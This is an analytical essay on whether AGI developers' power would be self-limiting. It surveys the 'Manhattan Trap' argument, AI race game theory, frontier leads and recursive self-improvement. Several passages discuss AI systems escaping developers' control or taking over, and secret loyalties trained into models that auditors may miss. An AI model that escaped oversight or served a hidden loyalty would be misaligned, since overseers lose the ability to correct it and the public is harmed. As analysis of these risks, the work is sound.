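# Would the power of the first AGI developers limit itself?

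## What power could the first AGI developers gain, and what might limit it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Several companies are trying to build it. A small literature covers how the distribution of power would change if one company or government built it first. Some writers expect that developer to gain more economic, political and military power than anyone has held before. Others reply that power on this scale would be self-limiting, meaning that its growth would produce the forces that stop or reverse it.

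The main reference for the worry about concentrated power is 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 and updated that December. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about the full automation of human labour, the same researchers gave a 50% chance only by 2116, so the forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded. The survey predates the advances of 2026. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years.

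Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that happens because AI systems do the AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined, including their nuclear deterrents.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, but it would not settle the question of power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a misaligned AGI strong enough to dominate humanity might take over, while a fully aligned one would work for whoever controls it, including people with thoughtless or malicious goals.

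### Who the first developer might be

The first AGI developer would most likely be a company, since companies have the most advanced systems today. Few companies work at the frontier because it is so expensive. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost $480 million. Control within the company could end up with a handful of executives if AI systems replace most of the staff and the firm restricts access to its best models for safety reasons.

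A government could also gain this power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that states in an AI race would nationalise their developers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government merges AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

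It can be hard to tell whether a company or the state is in control. In a hypothetical scenario from the 80,000 Hours profile, the US government puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives, which formally makes the state the first developer. The leading company gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, its executives shape every major decision without ever having seized power.

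### Why AGI might concentrate power

Large undertakings have always needed many people who were willing enough to keep working. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. A developer that could run millions of AI workers would depend far less on people's consent.

Roughly half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar share might go to AI labour once AI surpasses people at most tasks. Owners of capital would gain at the expense of workers. Governments would also have less of a selfish reason to keep taxpayers healthy and productive if most government revenue came from AI companies.

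AI could also make leaders less dependent on people who might disobey them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, while company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could do much of what these people do. The July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, whose author writes in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI or Harvard, imagines a tax agency staffed by AI that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government used it to target political opponents. Loyal AI could also make coups easier, since plotters have usually needed other people to go along.

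AGI may not make human work worthless. Earlier automation moved power between groups without doing so. The printing press helped city merchants against the church, and factories helped capitalists against landowners. Wages could even rise for a time if the tasks that only humans can do became the bottleneck in a fast-growing economy. But this would no longer hold if AI became better and cheaper than humans at nearly everything, which is the leading companies' goal.

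The second driver is automated AI research. If a project builds systems that do AI research as well as its own staff, it can run many copies at once. The improvements they find make the systems better researchers, so the next improvements come sooner. A rival that started a few months behind might then fall much further behind in capability, although it could begin an intelligence explosion of its own. How large a lead would become and how long it would last are both disputed. People at leading AI companies now discuss the idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the question, and its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

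A temporary lead matters most if its holder can make it permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two fairly mundane ways leaders could do this: filing broad patents on an unprecedented scale, and using a moment of influence to write national and international rules in their own favour. At the extreme, a single country, company or person could end up with almost all the power in the world.

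The two drivers can operate separately. Ten equally matched companies could automate most jobs, and workers would lose their bargaining power no matter which company sold the systems. One project could also pull far ahead while most people still had jobs and could strike. In the worst cases for the distribution of power, both happen.

### Why one kind of power may not become another

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. He traces it to four partly independent sources: ideological, economic, military and political. This is a reason to assess each kind of power the first developer might gain separately, rather than treat power as a single quantity. The table applies Mann's scheme to a private company that reaches AGI first.

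| Source | What it rests on | What AGI might add | What the company might still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shared meaning, norms and ritual | AI advisers and persuasion campaigns that tilt what people believe | Public trust |
| Economic | Producing and trading what people need | Income from AI labour; new technologies | Chips, energy and factories that others own |
| Military | Organised violence | Cyber-attack; weapons design | Armed forces |
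| Political | Regulation of a territory | Lobbying; governments that depend on its systems | Legal authority, courts and votes |

The first AGI developers might face more limits on their power than enthusiasts tend to assume, even on their economic power. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer outside that group depends on suppliers that could refuse to serve it. A government that reached AGI first would be in a different position because it would already have armed forces and legal authority.

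Mann distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. He argues that science has hugely increased collective power but confers very little distributive power. In his example, physicists made nuclear power possible, and then economic, political and military power holders decided what to do with it. Others could similarly decide what to do with AGI once developers have built it. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a company with AGI might be able to replace the officials and soldiers it served, which the physicists could not do.

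Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* uses the same model but emphasises that one kind of organisational power can turn into any other: wealth buys political influence, and armies overthrow governments. His historical examples support both readings of the model. In medieval Europe, weak states left merchants with an independence that Chinese merchants never had under strong states. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry beat mounted nobles in a series of battles, and the nobles had to turn to the state for a standing army. This change in military technique shifted political power over generations.

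Schroeder notes in *The IEMP model and its critics* that scholars dispute Mann's separation of military from political power. If the critics are right, a company that captured a government would not need to gain military power separately.

Conversion is possible, but it takes time and requires other people to yield. Companies are also small relative to the world economy. Walmart, which has the highest revenue in the figures 80,000 Hours uses, takes in about 0.6% of world output. 80,000 Hours estimates that to outgrow the rest of the world, a country or company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept that factions inside it might later copy the method.

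### What might limit this power

Three arguments hold that the first developer's power would call up its own limits.

- Popular unrest might restrain the developer, because AI that takes away people's work and political influence gives them a reason to resist. While they can still vote, strike and protest, they also have the means.
- Governments and rival states might retaliate, because none of them wants to live under somebody else's permanent dominance. The closer the developer comes to dominance, the stronger their reason to regulate, seize, sabotage or attack it first.
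- The developers might lose control of their own systems, since their power consists of what those systems will do for them. The more they delegate and the faster they race, the less able they are to check that the systems still obey.

"The Manhattan Trap" argues that a race for dominance is self-defeating because it could lead to war or to losing control of the AI.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world. Its profile of the problem warns that strikes and uprisings would become less effective once machines did the work and the fighting, but also gives reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI capabilities might hit a low ceiling, or the research feedback loop might turn out weak, so that laggards catch up. Voters, the press and today's powerful people would fight to keep the power they have. Fear of misaligned systems could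 slow deployment and deter a would-be usurper, because the AI might turn on its user. Hadshar, who wrote the profile, concludes that concentration is far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning.

The 2030 essay argues that a "permanent underclass" is not tenable as long as the United States keeps its democratic system, because dislike of AI already unites voters of both parties and a government would have to respond to widespread economic pain. But it also questions whether that system will hold, since the executive branch has adopted AI faster than the legislature and the courts that are supposed to check it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail.

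That demand is fair, and it applies equally to optimists, who need to explain how the mechanisms would work. A check is anything that stops a holder of power from gaining more, using it freely or keeping it. Any proposed check needs a satisfactory answer to each of five questions.

1. Would someone notice in time? Companies and governments have reasons to hide what their systems can do, and progress may be too fast for outsiders to follow. A developer could also train a secret loyalty into its systems, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and auditors might lack the access or the tools to find it.

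2. Could they act? Opponents need something that the developer cannot do without, such as labour, chips, legal permission or physical safety. AGI might remove the developer's need for some of these sooner than others.

3. Would they want to? It is in almost everyone's interest to prevent extreme concentration, yet people may not see it that way at the time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. Fear of a foreign rival could have a similar effect.

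4. Would they act before lock-in? Lock-in is a distribution of power that those outside it can no longer reverse. Human dictators die, and their successors often change course, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. Resistance that would have worked in the first year may be useless in the tenth.

5. Would the result disperse the power, move it, or destroy what was at stake? Stopping a company is not the same as spreading its power around. Closer government oversight of AI firms, for instance, would make a seizure of power by executives harder and might make one by officials easier. A war over the data centres, or an AI system that escaped everyone's control, would also end the developer's dominance, at a price that nobody who hoped for a limit had in mind.

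## How does the argument that this power would defeat itself run?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They address people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. They accept these people's assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that the same assumptions make the race a disaster for whoever enters it. Because this is an internal critique, readers who reject the assumptions can ignore the conclusion, but they also lose the usual reason for racing.

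One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain what Katzke and Futerman call a "decisive military advantage", which is close to a decisive strategic advantage. They add that the jump in capability would have to be sudden, or other states could keep up by building their own systems.

They also assume that states understand what superintelligence could do and act rationally to protect their own survival, without wanting to expand. This view of states is known as defensive realism.

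### The three barriers

On these assumptions, a state has to get past three dangers in turn to win the race.

The first risk is war, because a nuclear power that expects a rival to gain the means to disarm it has a reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might limit the strike to cyberattacks or conventional weapons, gambling that the rival would not respond with nuclear war.

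Katzke and Futerman see three ways a US project might escape this danger and find none convincing. China and Russia might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, electricity use and researchers' movements would probably give it away. China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage makes matters worse for the leader, because if China can steal the models, the lead shrinks, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

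War could also start less deliberately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

The next barrier is loss of control, where the developers can no longer direct, correct or stop their AI systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is worse and more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. It is worse because a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. It is more likely because the system would have to outclass every rival AI as well as every army, which suggests extremely fast progress. Control methods that worked on one generation of systems might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones. A race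 would also draw staff and money away from control research.

The last barrier is domestic. The few people directing the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country that the United States had over China, which would make a coup far easier. Liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people. Katzke and Futerman argue that the AI would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. They doubt that a rushed and secret project could work out how to build such an AI.

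A shorter adaptation, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), claims that the three barriers make winning "nearly impossible". The original paper claims only that racing is extremely dangerous, which is easier to defend.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

A race could be inevitable even if it would be terrible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and prefers to race only if the other races.

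The payoff table in their paper does not show this game if it follows the usual convention of putting the row player's payoff first. It gives a state 2 for restraint against a racing rival and only 1 for racing as well. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter. Swapping the payoffs in the two mixed outcomes gives the game that their text describes:

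| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 restrains itself, State 1 gets 10 for restraint and 2 for racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, which means neither state can gain by changing course alone.

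The corrected table also shows how much a state would need to trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 50%. The worse the race looks, the less certain each side needs to be of the other's restraint, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace.

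They also give an example in which a rational state does build superintelligence. American leaders believe there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. They regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, so they go ahead. If inspections lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%, they would have reason to stop.

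Inspectors may not be able to provide that assurance. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to be separate from the civilian economy, which would make it easy to recognise. But companies have so far sold their models at each stage of development, and there may be no obvious point at which commercial AI research becomes a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

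The payoffs are also open to question. Mutual restraint scores so highly partly because defensive realists assume that states want to survive rather than dominate. Suppose instead that a government values dominance at 100, the status quo at 70 and ruin at 0, and that its rival has agreed to hold back. The government would still gain by racing if it put the chance of ruin below 30%. A purely defensive government, which values the status quo as highly as dominance, would do better to hold back if racing carried any real chance of ruin. The advocates of racing whom Katzke and Futerman quote seem to want more than survival. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

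The research organisation RAND has published a formal model that allows for both games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model has four quantities:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
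- *B* is the payoff to the other country.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example from misuse, war or loss of control.

If both keep to the baseline pace, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating alone pays, and that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, when

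(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When the left side is smaller than *c*, the countries are in a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost *c* is 10, and in a coordination game if it is 40. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because once one country accelerates, both bear the cost anyway and the other would only lose ground by staying slow.

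Katzke and Futerman in effect claim that *c* is very large. But a decisive advantage would also make coming second much worse, which lowers *B* and raises the left side of the condition. Their argument therefore works only if the danger grows faster than the prize. They give good reasons to think the danger would grow, but do not show that it would grow faster. Abraham and colleagues treat the costs and rewards as independent and leave any link between them to future work.

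Cooperation also means something different in the two papers. Katzke and Futerman want neither state to build superintelligence. In the RAND model, exactly one country always develops AGI, and cooperation only means that both work to develop it at the slower pace. The winner still collects *A*, so even perfect cooperation would leave one country with whatever power AGI brings.

The RAND report includes a version in which the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower development brings greater rewards in the meantime. Those rewards would matter little if both governments thought AGI was about to arrive.

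Small changes to the payoffs can change the kind of game being played. In one round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Each player also does better by playing unsafe, whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players accumulate a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both do better by always being safe once the total risk exceeds about 13%. Game theory can show what follows from a given level of risk, but the level in a real race has to be estimated by other means.

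### Does a dangerous race mean limited power?

The winner's power might not be limited even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the race. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 0.6 chance of passing each of the three barriers. If the chances are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. If they are fully correlated, so that passing one barrier means passing the others, the chance is 0.6.

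We have reason to expect some correlation, since a very competent government might be better at protecting its data centres, testing its AI systems and supervising the people in charge. But secrecy might prevent an attack while making domestic abuse harder to stop, and moving fast might leave less time both for rivals to strike and for control research. If such trade-offs are strong enough, the chance of passing all three barriers could be lower than 0.22. We therefore can't infer much about the odds just from knowing that there are three barriers. Even 0.22 would be a high chance of somebody gaining unchecked power.

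The third barrier also differs from the other two because it stops only someone who wants to preserve democracy. A dictator, or an official planning a coup, would see the concentration of power at home as a benefit. They would have only two barriers to pass, and their chance of passing both would be 0.36 if the barriers were independent.

More importantly, power can be dangerous to seek without being hard to keep. A group that got past all three barriers could defeat any foreign army, rely on its AI systems and overpower domestic opponents. Katzke and Futerman's argument includes nothing that would limit the group's power after that.

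Failure would not necessarily disperse the power either. Failure at the third barrier, for instance, would leave it with a small group of people. In this argument, power stays dispersed mainly because states foresee these dangers and agree not to race.

That requires every state capable of racing to take the dangers seriously, and a state that underestimates them is the most likely to go ahead. This problem doesn't arise in the RAND model, where both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way. Governments in the model also guide their companies' choices, but a real company may have commercial reasons to race even when its government would prefer restraint.

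The argument is also weaker if AI's advantages arrive gradually. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive, because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread across borders. But a smaller, slower advantage would also give rivals less reason to attack, developers more time to keep their systems under control, and the people in charge less power over everyone else.

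The argument in "The Manhattan Trap" is about superintelligence that can overpower every rival state. It offers much less protection against a developer whose power is great but falls short of that. A company could use AGI to dominate several industries and gain great influence over its own government without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent, and China would have little reason to go to war over that.

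### Might concentrated power be benign?

Some people accept that a few rulers could gain secure control over superintelligence, but think those rulers would probably use it well. Seth Herd defends this view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Herd argues that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers often did harm because they were competing for wealth, afraid of being overthrown, or badly informed. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have much less reason to fear anyone, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

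Herd expects such rulers to become better people over time, and puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10%. Herd also thinks it would be more dangerous to give many people AI that could invent new weapons or build still stronger AI. Herd does not describe concentrated power as safe, and would prefer that nobody built AGI until there were better plans for it.

One commenter mocked the argument as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that people who hurt others for a small profit or pleasure are simply bad people, and that a motive does not excuse their cruelty. Herd replied that since profit would no longer be a motive, rulers would only need somewhat more empathy than sadism for the future to be good on average.

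That reply overlooks that a ruler could wish people well and still force a religion or ideology on them, or could care so much about some other project that they gave people's welfare little weight. No past ruler has had an obedient superintelligence, so history is a weak guide for optimists as well as pessimists. Even a 1–10% risk would be very high if the result were permanent.

Herd's argument does not support the idea that power would limit itself. It depends on rulers being secure, which they would not be if foreign states could still attack them or their own citizens could still overthrow them. According to Herd, those threats are part of what made past rulers cruel. The period before a ruler became secure could therefore be especially dangerous, and its length would depend partly on how quickly rivals could catch up.

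## How long would the first developer's lead last?

New laws, lawsuits, sanctions and strikes all take time to work, and so does a rival's attempt to catch up. A short lead would itself limit the first developer, because the developer would have to turn its advantage into lasting power before others had the same technology. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon only four years after the United States did.

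### Leads today

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the top place by June 2026, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of those leads, at 98 days.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because sometimes the model that takes the lead is its own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, so the company was ahead for more than six months in total. The gap between the top models can also be too small to mean much. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty of several points in each score.

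Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025. In the four-month estimate, an open model has caught up once its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. If it had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The true gap may be larger still, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best systems.

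Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and 14 months. That comparison dates from around the end of 2025, but scores from the first half of 2026 fit it. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, scored 153.2, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier. Qwen3.7-Max was eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

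Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 (reported in Business Today, 2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. But the State of AI Report notes that no Chinese model has taken and held first place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

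Part of this disagreement is about whether to measure the lead in percentages or months. A lead of 2.7% may still amount to months, since Qwen3.7-Max was only 5% behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index and that gap corresponded to a lag of more than half a year. Lags in months are also hard to measure because companies release models at intervals. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a trailing model to the nearest frontier model above or below it will over- or underestimate the lag, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

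### How rivals catch up

Copying a discovery is usually easier than making one. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two examples in its speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). OpenAI announced o1 with a graph showing that its performance rose with more computing time, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

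Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, interviewed contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A new colleague who already knew that those ideas failed could have saved them much of that time.

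A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. This requires only the access that any customer has, so a company that sells access to its best model makes that model easier to imitate.

A rival could close the gap faster by stealing the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights has the finished model. The rival would still need enough chips to run it, and would fall behind again if it could not make the next improvement itself. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the rival could use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

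Ordinary trade would spread the technology further. Forethought expects AI to be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach German workers to build better robots in an existing German factory, and the robots would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell such services, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

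### How a leader can stay ahead

The leader can keep its best systems to itself or share them with only a few partners. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. There was a good reason to let defenders go first, but doing so also gave a few organisations a powerful capability that everyone else lacked.

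Companies' own staff may get new models early too. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher began rising steeply in late July 2026 and reached about $600 a day by the end of August. The programmer Simon Willison guesses that the rise began when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. If Willison (2026) is right, OpenAI could use the model about a month before its customers could. A month's lead matters little at today's pace, but it would matter much more if the model could greatly speed up work on its successor.

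Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. If only a small group inside the company knew what the systems could do, outside scientists could not check whether the systems were under control, and the public, the courts and the legislature could not object to how the group used them.

Some secrecy is still useful because it makes theft harder and gives rivals less to copy. But a developer can keep its methods secret and still disclose what its systems can do. Kokotajlo's objection applies most strongly to hiding capabilities, which protects the developer from imitators far less than hiding methods does.

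Automated research could make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems did most of the work, fewer people would know the important details and be able to leak them, sell them or take them to a competitor. A leader whose systems were better at cyber operations might also be harder to hack.

Computing power, or compute, is another advantage. Forethought suggests that a company with a temporary lead could attract more investment and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It could use them to run experiments as well as to train its next model. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A rival with stolen weights but few chips could not experiment at the same rate.

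These methods are in tension, because a leader that keeps its best model private gives up revenue it could spend on chips, but selling access helps others catch up. Investors or a government could pay instead, but they would probably want some control in return. A laboratory that pauses training to fix a safety problem also loses some of its lead.

### Could automated research make a small lead decisive?

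The leader would gain most if its AI systems could speed up AI research enough to set off an intelligence explosion. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated how large such an explosion would be if it came from better software without more chips. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures are guesses and assume that AI has already automated AI research.

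If AI progress were three times as fast as it is today, a short lead would give the leader a much larger advantage in capability. At today's pace of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lead amounts to about five points. If the pace tripled for both the leader and its rival, the same four months would amount to 14 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The most careful attempt to work out whether such an acceleration has begun comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Automation is not enough for this, because new ideas also become harder to find. In their model, the acceleration is self-sustaining when

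(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so this term is 1.
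- The effect of capability on research is how much more research gets done when the available AI improves. They have almost no direct evidence for this term.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 if capability is measured as the exponential of the ECI. On this estimate, tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

The middle term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

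To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

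However, the effect is probably growing, and an average over more than a year could hide a much higher figure for the newest models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that AI progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. Outsiders who waited for a visible jump might therefore notice the self-amplification too late.

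There are reasons to expect any acceleration to fade. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR's test with the training contest is consistent with this. People had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR then let six AI models start from an already highly optimised version and spend up to $10,000 each, and they added only small improvements. AI research might also run short of data or of compute for experiments.

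Progress could also accelerate in only some areas. AI systems might become much better at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making algorithms more efficient or proving theorems, but improve more slowly at messier work. A developer could then be far ahead in software and mathematics but not much better than its rivals at running factories, supplying an army or governing a country.

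### Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that grew fast enough could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Suppose that the leader starts with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 25/75, or 1/3. At 99% of world output the ratio would be 99, which is 297 times higher. It rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year, so the number of years needed is

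ln(297) / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 24.

The answer changes a great deal with the growth rates:

| Leader's growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 | 87 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 | 37 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 | 71 |

Even 24 years is far longer than today's AI leads of weeks or months. If the leader grew by 30% for one year and the others then caught up with its growth rate, its share would rise only from 25% to 30%. Five years of 30% growth would bring it to 52%. Over 24 years, rivals would also have time to respond by regulation, sabotage or attack.

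The assumption about how much the technology spreads to other countries matters most. If other countries could copy enough of it to grow by 20% a year, the leader would need 71 years instead of 24. Forethought considers this the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. To prevent such copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad and keep out spies and hackers. Forethought thinks this is most likely if a group of allies restricted authoritarian rivals' access to technology, as the United States already does with AI chips, or if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate.

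Resource limits could also keep the result from holding. After 24 years of 30% growth, the leader's output would be more than 500 times what it was at the start. Even if it needed only a tenth as much energy per unit of output, it would use more than 50 times as much energy as at the start. The need for permits, mines and power stations might slow its growth long before then.

Constant growth rates may be too pessimistic about the leader's chances, though. Forethought argues that growth could keep accelerating after AGI, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. It acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. A simple version of the idea is

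*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Output shoots towards infinity as *t* approaches 1/(*kY*₀), which no real economy could do, but the formula shows why size would matter. The larger economy takes off first, and a small initial lead becomes enormous.

Trade reverses this result for a country that starts with 25% of world output. If the other countries trade freely with each other, they act as a single economy with 75% of world output, and in this model they take off in a third of the time the leader would. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output before it cut itself off. Forethought thinks it could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

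Cutting off trade would still lower the leader's output, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to learn to build the machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies to chip factories, for example. Forethought replies that the leader might accept a temporary fall in output if the economy were doubling every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

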